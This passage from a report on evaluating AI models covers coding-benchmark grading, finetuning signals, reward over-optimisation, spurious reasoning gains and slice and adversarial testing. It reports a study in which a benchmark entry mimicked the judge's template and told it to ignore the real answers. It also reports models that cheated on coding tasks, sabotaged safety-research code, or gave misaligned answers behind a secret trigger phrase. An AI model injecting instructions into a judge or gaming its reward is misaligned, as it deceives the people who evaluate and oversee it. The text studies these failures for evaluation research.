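| The patch solves an open-ended problem | An LLM adapts the tests to the model's choice of names and wording, then the tests run |
| The software still builds and follows formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The model's own tests are useful | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
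| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with an LLM check |
| The code is readable and fits the project | An LLM judge compares it with a written standard |

Adapting the tests directly addresses the problem in the pylint task, where a patch failed because of a function's name, but an LLM that rewrites a test could accidentally make it easier. Running the model's tests on the old code catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. A test that always fails would still get through this check, so other checks are needed too.

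Maintainers mark each requirement as a blocker, meaning they would not merge a patch that misses it, or as a non-blocker, such as a minor point of style. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all requirements that it meets.

The maintainers also tested their own grading rules by trying to cheat them. Each played a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to get a pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch. Cognition had Devin look for further ways to cheat. To find false negatives, the maintainers wrote a correct patch that differed from the expected one and checked that it passed. They also had to write four patches of different quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to check that the rules scored them differently.

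Lu and colleagues say that this made the benchmark much more accurate, but they describe the improvement in two different ways. In one place they report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another they report 81% fewer misclassifications, which would include false negatives, than other leading benchmarks. Either would be a big improvement, but both claims come from Cognition's own analysis.

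One of the published tasks shows how much depends on the maintainers' judgment. The task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings, and to use it throughout the program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the others. Users would see the same text, but the patch fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues explain that if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, the lines of a single warning will end up in different places.

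That is a sensible reason to ask for a change, though another maintainer might have merged the patch. Rejecting a working patch over something the task didn't spell out also resembles what OpenAI called a narrow test. The cases differ in whether a careful programmer could have worked out the requirement. Nobody could guess the exact wording of scikit-learn's warning, but an experienced programmer might well foresee the problem with `LOG_WARNING`. Deciding which unstated requirements are fair takes judgment, and METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

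### FrontierCode's scores

Scores from different versions of FrontierCode aren't comparable. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. The Decoder reported scores of 29.3% for the newer Claude Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8, which must be from the 50-task version because the Opus 4.8 score matches. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

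A revised version, 1.1, followed. Models may use the internet, but a run now scores zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the independent research group Epoch AI.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, introduced larger tasks from more projects. On average, the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1. Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions:

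| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The best and worst of these models were 11 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0, so the new version separates them better.

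The top score of 45.5% includes partial credit for patches that meet every blocker and depends strongly on the blockers themselves, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's patches. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, it would meet all of them 59% of the time if there were five but only 48% if there were seven, so its score would fall even if it wrote the same code.

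Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should find and fix both. Users care about this kind of thoroughness, but SWE-bench tests often don't measure it.

However, the standard may be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its reviews often uncovered subtle problems in the original code, including a security hole it reported to the maintainers. If those original patches would fail the benchmark, the benchmark measures whether code meets a careful expert's standard rather than whether a project would accept it.

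Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells Devin and, as its *Research* page describes, trains its own coding models, which include SWE-2. The new version didn't help SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the rubrics the way OpenAI's engineers checked the tests in SWE-Bench Pro.

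### Audit trails for leaderboards

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would record who reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did about contamination, and how uncertain the scores are. If some tasks are more trustworthy than others, it would also include a separate score for the more trustworthy ones.

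Scoring the flawed tasks separately could change which model looks better. Suppose two models each pass 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. One passes 31 of the 82 flawed tasks and the other passes none. Both score 80% overall, but the first scores 88% on the remaining 418 tasks and the second scores 96%. Outsiders can't make this calculation for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the results of its 2026 audits without saying which tasks it had judged flawed. After its 2024 review, it had released the reviewers' labels for every task.

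Companies do disclose some doubts about their benchmark scores. In April 2026 OpenAI added a note to GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, saying that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic noted that its checks had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised by Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still published the scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that such scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

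Internal benchmarks are even harder to judge. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not say what the test contains. Ganhotra wants the same disclosure for these tests as for public ones.

A full audit trail would also have a drawback, because developers would know exactly what to train for if the unstated requirements of a public test were published.

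### Did better tests lead to better models?

These repairs most clearly changed scores and rankings, not the models themselves. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI removed bad tasks, and ChatGPT fell behind two open models when Liu and colleagues added tests. The repairs also changed which results companies report. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic cited FrontierCode when it launched Claude Fable 5.

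There is much less evidence that the repairs changed how anyone trains a model. METR's maintainers found that code quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic released both in 2025, before FrontierCode existed. Fable 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode is also unlikely to be a response to the benchmark, because Fable 5 and FrontierCode both came out in June 2026. Fable 5 also did better on SWE-Bench Pro, so its lead may simply reflect a generally stronger model.

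Cognition is in the best position to train a model against FrontierCode's rubrics, since it wrote them and owns the tasks. It has not said that it did. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version, which could be because Cognition had tuned the model to the old version or because SWE-2 is weaker on larger tasks.

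## Which measures guide finetuning, and which mislead it?

Finetuning costs far less than pretraining, so developers can produce dozens of versions of a model and need a fast way to tell which is best. They mostly rely on five signals:

| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | The model is memorising its training examples | Good answers that differ from the reference text |
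| Task accuracy | The model gets more questions of a known kind right | Damage outside the task |
| Human preference | People like the answers | Errors that the raters can't spot |
| LLM judge | People would probably like the answers | The same errors, plus the judge's own biases |
| Learned reward | Answers resemble those that people preferred | The point where more training makes answers worse |

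### Loss on held-out text

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −log p, and developers average this over many tokens. Loss on held-out text usually falls during training, then rises as the model memorises its training examples. Textbooks advise stopping training when this loss is lowest.

Using held-out loss to decide when to stop finetuning can end it too early. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by copying a stronger model's demonstrations. In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, held-out loss was lowest after the first pass through the data. But the version that answered the most questions correctly always came from the third pass or later.

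Loss and accuracy can both rise because loss also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on eight of them and 0.4 on the other two, so it gets 80% right with an average loss of 0.59. After more training, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.001 on one. It now gets 90% right, but its loss has risen to 0.70 because of one very confident mistake.

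Loss seems more reliable in pretraining. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every training variant that lowered the loss also beat the baseline's average accuracy, although the variants' ranking by loss only loosely matched their ranking by accuracy. The models were small, at 150 million parameters, and their benchmark scores were too noisy to rank them precisely.

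Held-out loss also becomes useful again if reinforcement learning will follow. Developers often finetune a model on worked solutions, then reward it for right answers. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models this way and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For one Llama model, the score after the first stage explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. More passes over the same examples kept raising the first score, but the final score stopped improving or even fell. Models whose held-out loss had risen sharply gained less from reinforcement learning.

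The other good predictor was pass@k for a large k. This makes sense because this kind of reinforcement learning makes no progress on a problem unless at least one of several attempts is right. A developer who plans to release the model after the first stage should therefore choose by accuracy, while one who plans a second stage should also look at loss and pass@k.

### Human raters and imitation models

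Many finetuned models write free text, which a program can't easily mark right or wrong. The obvious way to evaluate this text is to ask people which answer they prefer.

In 2023 many developers were finetuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

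But on tests with checkable answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help. The models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, and the raters often missed the factual errors. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the best imitation model wrote a tidy introduction and a list of differences, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

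The raters were partly right, since the imitation models did follow instructions much better than before. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that training on conversations made the models worse at the benchmarks' format, so the benchmark scores may exaggerate the lack of progress. But a developer who looked only at the ratings would have believed that the models knew far more than they did.

Imitation can teach real skills if the training data covers them. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 synthetic examples resembling one factual benchmark, its accuracy on that benchmark rose sharply. Imitation has also improved reasoning in newer models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model finetuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It solved 26.0% of the problems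 in the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, while the model it was finetuned from solved 7.3%.

### LLM judges

Human ratings are slow, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. In AlpacaEval, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The result is a win rate, which is 50% if the two models are equally good.

Early versions of AlpacaEval strongly favoured long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by changing only the baseline model's prompt. The model won 64.3% of comparisons against its own normal answers when asked to be as detailed as possible, but only 22.9% when asked to be concise.

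They corrected for this by fitting a formula to the judge's past decisions:

chance of winning = logistic(quality + length effect + instruction effect)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and the instruction effect on how hard the task is for the baseline. Setting the length effect to zero estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. For a model with a quality of −0.4, a length effect of 0.8 and no instruction effect, this lowers the win rate from 60% to 40%.

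With the correction, the verbose version of the baseline scored 51.6% and the concise version scored 41.9%. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain the increase.

A correction like this only removes a bias that somebody has already noticed. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "model" that gave the same useless reply to every instruction. Flattering the judge failed, and replies that just asked for a high rating won less than 1% of the time. But the judge reads both answers inside a standard form, so the researchers wrote a reply that looked like part of that form. It contained an instruction to ignore the real answers, followed by a fake comparison between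 two empty ones, arranged so that the judge would choose the cheating entry.

This reply won 76.8% of comparisons after the length correction. Adding a string of odd text, which the researchers found by random search, raised its win rate to 86.5%, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. The length correction even helped this cheat because the reply was short. Without the correction, the version with the added text won 76.9%.

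An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a reply by accident when comparing finished models. The risk is greater when the judge supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, since training will reinforce any working trick the model stumbles on. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, notes that a model too weak to produce the trigger can't exploit it.

The judge in both studies dates from 2023, and newer judges may well resist that particular reply. But in 2025 *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that several judges, including some of the strongest then available, sometimes marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". Judges are more dependable on narrower jobs. In *Same Answer, New Box* (October 2026), Lyu had LLMs read responses to multiple-choice questions and report which option each response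 had chosen. The LLMs agreed with a rule-based program in almost every case where the program found an answer.

### When a learned reward stops helping

Developers can also train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its score as the reward in finetuning. This reward model only approximates what people want, so if training continues far enough, the answers can get worse while the score keeps improving. This effect is called over-optimisation.

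In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, because the experiment would have required huge numbers of human ratings. They called this model's score the "gold" reward. They had the model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

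They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far a model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on such things as the size of the reward model. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of n answers would give:

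| Answers generated (n) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers would be no better than choosing from 6. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula isn't just a curve fitted after the fact.

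The decline in gold reward suggests that the reward model is systematically wrong about the unusual answers that heavy optimisation produces. Random errors don't easily explain it. If the model's score were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing higher scores would still improve the gold reward, only more slowly.

Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving too far from the original, but in this experiment the penalty only had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

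*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the shape of the curve is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

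The 2024 study used the gold reward and GPT-4 verdicts as stand-ins for human judgment, so its results can't establish a safe stopping point for a real product. They do show, however, that the learned reward can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after those measures peak.

### False gains in reasoning research

Mathematics seems to avoid this problem because a program can check the final answer. Since 2025 many researchers have used such checks as rewards and reported large improvements in reasoning. In several cases, however, the score before training was too low, which inflated the reported improvement.

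Small tests caused some of the confusion. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. Open-RS1 had reportedly made large gains over the model it started from, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In the retest, it scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. Most similar models showed no reliable gain either, though DeepScaleR did.

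Reinforcement learning helped models that had only been pretrained. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and three versions trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. But the finetuned version that Qwen's developers had already released scored 82.9%, higher than all three.

The strangest results came from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. They reported a score of 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, about 15 points lower than in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test. The choice of starting score makes a big difference:

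| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Certain wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random choice | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer written in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection and found low starting scores in most of the seven popular papers they examined. In some cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better test. The last column may understate the gains, because a better test could also raise the scores after training. But in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the *Spurious Rewards* team found that an irrelevant prompt could raise the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

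Shao and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing computer code, even though it can't run the code. It got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by only about 8 points, so something else must have changed too.

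They suggest that the training algorithm strengthens habits the model already has, because it limits how much each update can multiply a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, while one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good options, where the algorithm drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

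Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination instead. When they showed the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The model never did this on a newer benchmark. When they trained and tested it on freshly generated arithmetic, steady gains came only from correct rewards.

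Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree with both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to teach a model anything by itself, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and in another Qwen model, QwQ. Earlier studies mostly found little or no benefit outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and limits. Whichever explanation is right, a rising MATH-500 score for this model is weak evidence that a new reward works.

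Bugs can also weaken a baseline. Some newer methods mix training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning, and their inventors reported that this beat the older method of doing one after the other. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the advantage to errors in the training software behind the older method's scores. The main bug made the software use only the first of several small groups of examples before each update. Fixing it and a smaller bug raised the average score for training on worked solutions alone from 48.3 to 54.0. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards gave an average of 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. One mixed method still led on tests outside mathematics.

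The program that grades the answers can also create a false gain. Lyu compared three base models with four versions of them that a separate research group had trained on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests of other subjects. The base models usually stated their answer in a sentence, while the trained models more often put it in a box, where most grading programs look first. With grading programs copied from public code, training appeared to add 22.5 points on average. With a program that recognized both formats, the gain on the same answers was 4.0 points. Learning where to write the answer therefore accounted for 82% of the apparent gain. The effect didn't appear in a larger model trained in another way, so 82% isn't a general estimate.

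### Damage outside the task

A gain on the target task, even when measured correctly, doesn't show what else finetuning has changed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues finetuned two chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2, and from roughly 5% to roughly 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who checked only how well the models followed instructions would have missed this increase.

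A test of refusals misses some kinds of damage. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, or how to make money quickly. On eight such questions, about 20% of the finetuned model's answers were clearly malicious or otherwise at odds with human interests, while the original model gave no such answers. Some of the bad answers recommended violence or fraud, and others called for AI to rule over people.

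This model still refused most directly harmful requests, unlike a model finetuned to comply with them, so a test like Qi and colleagues' could have made it look fairly safe. The bad answers were also much rarer on a broader set of questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so insecure code alone didn't cause it. Another version behaved badly only when the prompt contained a secret phrase, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

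Later work found emergent misalignment in other settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by finetuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice, even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that finetuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

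### Choosing measures that fail differently

Two measures are most useful together when they have different weaknesses. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, crowd workers and GPT-4 largely agreed about the imitation models, but their agreement was weak evidence that the models were good, because a confident style could impress both. A short test of facts added much more information. Human or LLM preference ratings are therefore best combined with questions that have checkable answers.

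When developers finetune a model on a learned reward, they also need a measure that training doesn't optimise, such as fresh human ratings of several checkpoints. They can then stop when the ratings fall, even if the reward is still rising. For reasoning tasks, they need to compare the finetuned model's accuracy with that of the original model given a good prompt, using the same grader and enough runs to rule out chance. Testing the method on a second model family and on some problems newer than the training data helps to show whether the method is better or the gain is a quirk of one model.

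Whatever the finetuning target, developers should also run the same harmful requests and open questions before and after finetuning, and add agent tasks if people will use the model as an agent. These pairings are based on known failures, but no experiment has yet compared them. The checks take little effort relative to the harm of choosing the wrong model, though they detect only the kinds of damage someone has thought to look for.

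## Which evaluations find weaknesses that a good overall score hides?

A model can have a serious fault and still get a good overall score if the fault is rare or affects only one kind of case. Suppose a speech recognition program transcribes 960 of 1,000 recordings correctly, so its overall accuracy is 96%. If 50 of the speakers have the same regional accent and the program gets only 30 of their recordings right, it is 60% accurate on recordings with that accent and about 98% accurate on the rest. Half of its 40 mistakes are in 5% of the recordings.

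Scoring the slice separately exposes the problem, as the Gender Shades audit did for darker-skinned women. But a slice has fewer cases, so its score is less precise, and here the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. A developer who checks many slices will also find some that look bad by chance. If a model is 96% accurate on every kind of case and the developer divides 1,000 cases into 20 equal slices, at least one slice has about a 63% chance of scoring 90% or lower. Developers should therefore check a surprising result on new cases before acting on it.

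Finding a rare fault takes a large test. If a fault appears once in 1,000 prompts, a test of n prompts misses it with probability

(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ

If a model makes a certain error in 1 of every 1,000 responses, a test of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing the error at least once requires about 3,000 prompts, or in general about 3 divided by the error's rate. A chatbot that answers a million prompts a day would make the same error about 1,000 times.

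A test this large also needs a very accurate grader. The fault would appear about three times in 3,000 answers, while a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would raise about 30 false alarms. Someone would have to read all 33 flagged answers to find the three real failures.

A developer can find the fault with far fewer prompts by choosing ones that are likely to trigger it. If one in ten of these prompts triggers the fault, 29 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. But to choose them, the developer needs some idea of what the fault is.

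### Testing for a suspected shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied programs that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". The researchers suspected that programs often got such pairs right just by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

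They had good reason for this suspicion. MNLI, a standard training set for the task, has 392,702 examples. The shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 of them and the wrong answer in only 261. If MNLI's test set has the same proportions, a program that failed every example where the shortcut gives the wrong answer would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built a separate test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers three versions of the shortcut, and each version fails on half of its pairs:

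| The program says yes if the second sentence is | First sentence | Second sentence, which doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| An unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| A complete clause or phrase from the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

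The four programs tested included BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best at this task. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that only swapped two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

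A low score on an unusual test may just mean that the test is hard, so McCoy and colleagues also gave it to people. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, while the programs made nearly all their mistakes on questions with the same right answer. This imbalance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the low scores alone.

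The researchers then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. With these examples, BERT did very well on HANS, so the training data had been a large part of the problem. Its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A developer who looked only at that score would have seen little reason to add the new examples.

Training on the known failures did not always teach the general rule. In another experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training data. BERT handled a few of the missing types well, but it got 0% on passive sentences whose correct answer was yes. The extra data still contained many passive sentences whose correct answer was no, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of answering no to passive sentences.

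### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this kind of testing into a general method called CheckList. The tester lists skills that a model needs, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and tries up to three kinds of test for each. For a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, they might look like this:

| Kind of test | What it uses | Example |
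|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food" is negative |
| Invariance | A change that shouldn't affect the answer | Replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet leaves the label the same |
| Directional expectation | A change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet doesn't make the label more positive |

Invariance and directional tests compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the input, so nobody has to label the original text. A tester can also write a template with gaps for the verb and the noun, then fill the gaps from lists of words to get hundreds of cases.

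In late 2019 the researchers tested programs that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. On sentences like "The food is not poor", Google's program was wrong 54% of the time, Amazon's 29% and Microsoft's 19%. All three were wrong on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

Simple cases can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up even in a subset of an ordinary test. BERT was 91.5% accurate on film reviews that contained negation, but it failed on 85% of the sentences like the one about the plane. The reviews probably contained other clues to the writer's opinion.

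Comparing matched cases can also expose a bias that an average hides. Researchers gave a reading program sentences of the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The program wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was. The average failure rate of 46% suggests that the program struggles with negation, but not that it favours men.

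Ribeiro and colleagues also measured whether the method helps people find faults. They gave 18 language researchers and engineers two hours to test a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions. The numbers are averages for groups of six:

| Help given | Tests written | Tests that exposed a significant fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| List of skills | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List of skills and template software | 13.5 | 6.2 |

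A short list of things to check clearly made people test more widely. Those with the list covered more than seven skills each, compared with about three for those without it. Most of the benefit came from the list, and chance could explain the small difference between the last two groups. The participants rated the faults themselves, but a new rater gave almost the same totals. Some tests may have exposed the same underlying fault, so the last column may overstate the number of separate problems.

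CheckList also helped people who already knew their model well. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial programs thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they hadn't known about. Some involved negation, even though the team already had its own benchmark for it. The study had no comparison group for this session, so the team might have found some of the same bugs in five hours without CheckList.

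Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The commercial programs all correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the programs could still be unfair in ways that such simple sentences don't reveal.

### Asking people to fool the model

CheckList prompts testers to think about skills they might have overlooked. Testers can also be left to try anything they like and rewarded when the model fails. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website built for this. A participant writes an example and immediately sees the model's answer. If the model seems to be wrong, other people check that the participant's own answer is right. Researchers can then train a new model on the collected examples and start another round against it.

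In the first four tasks, 33 to 44% of the examples people produced caused verified failures. These tasks included judging whether a review is positive, which some researchers considered solved. Some of the faults could be fixed. After four rounds of collecting hate speech examples and retraining, the final model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests, higher than any model evaluated in the paper that introduced those tests.

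People deliberately looked for hard cases when building Dynabench, so a failure rate of 33% on it doesn't mean that the model fails a third of the time in ordinary use. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) goes further and argues that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of what a model can do, since the collection process requires some system to fail.

Building a test from one model's mistakes can also distort comparisons. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, with 20 mistakes in common. On a test made from A's 100 mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, even though both are 90% accurate on the full set. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are different rather than better. Such a test can also leave out necessary skills that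 the original model had mastered, so a new model could lack those skills without scoring lower.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, automatically removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model from four existing tests. They repeated this with 18 models to measure how much the choice of model matters. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

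The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, but they ranked models poorly. Scores on MNLI fell into such a narrow range that a few questions could change the ranking, which also depended on which model had done the filtering. Models built from the same base as the filtering model did especially badly. The method also kept too many questions on which human labellers disagreed, so some of the added difficulty came from disputed answers. Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two tests written by people, but two tests are too few for a firm conclusion.

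Kiela and colleagues accept that unnatural examples are a risk. They recommend including ordinary cases, keeping the tests from earlier rounds and having people try to fool several models. These steps reduce the distortion but raise the cost. Each verified example in one early collection cost about $1, compared with about 50 cents for an ordinary one, and examples get more expensive as models become harder to fool.

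Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer contest, in which people look for failures in several models and compare how hard they are to find in each. They would hold such contests occasionally and use ordinary tests the rest of the time.

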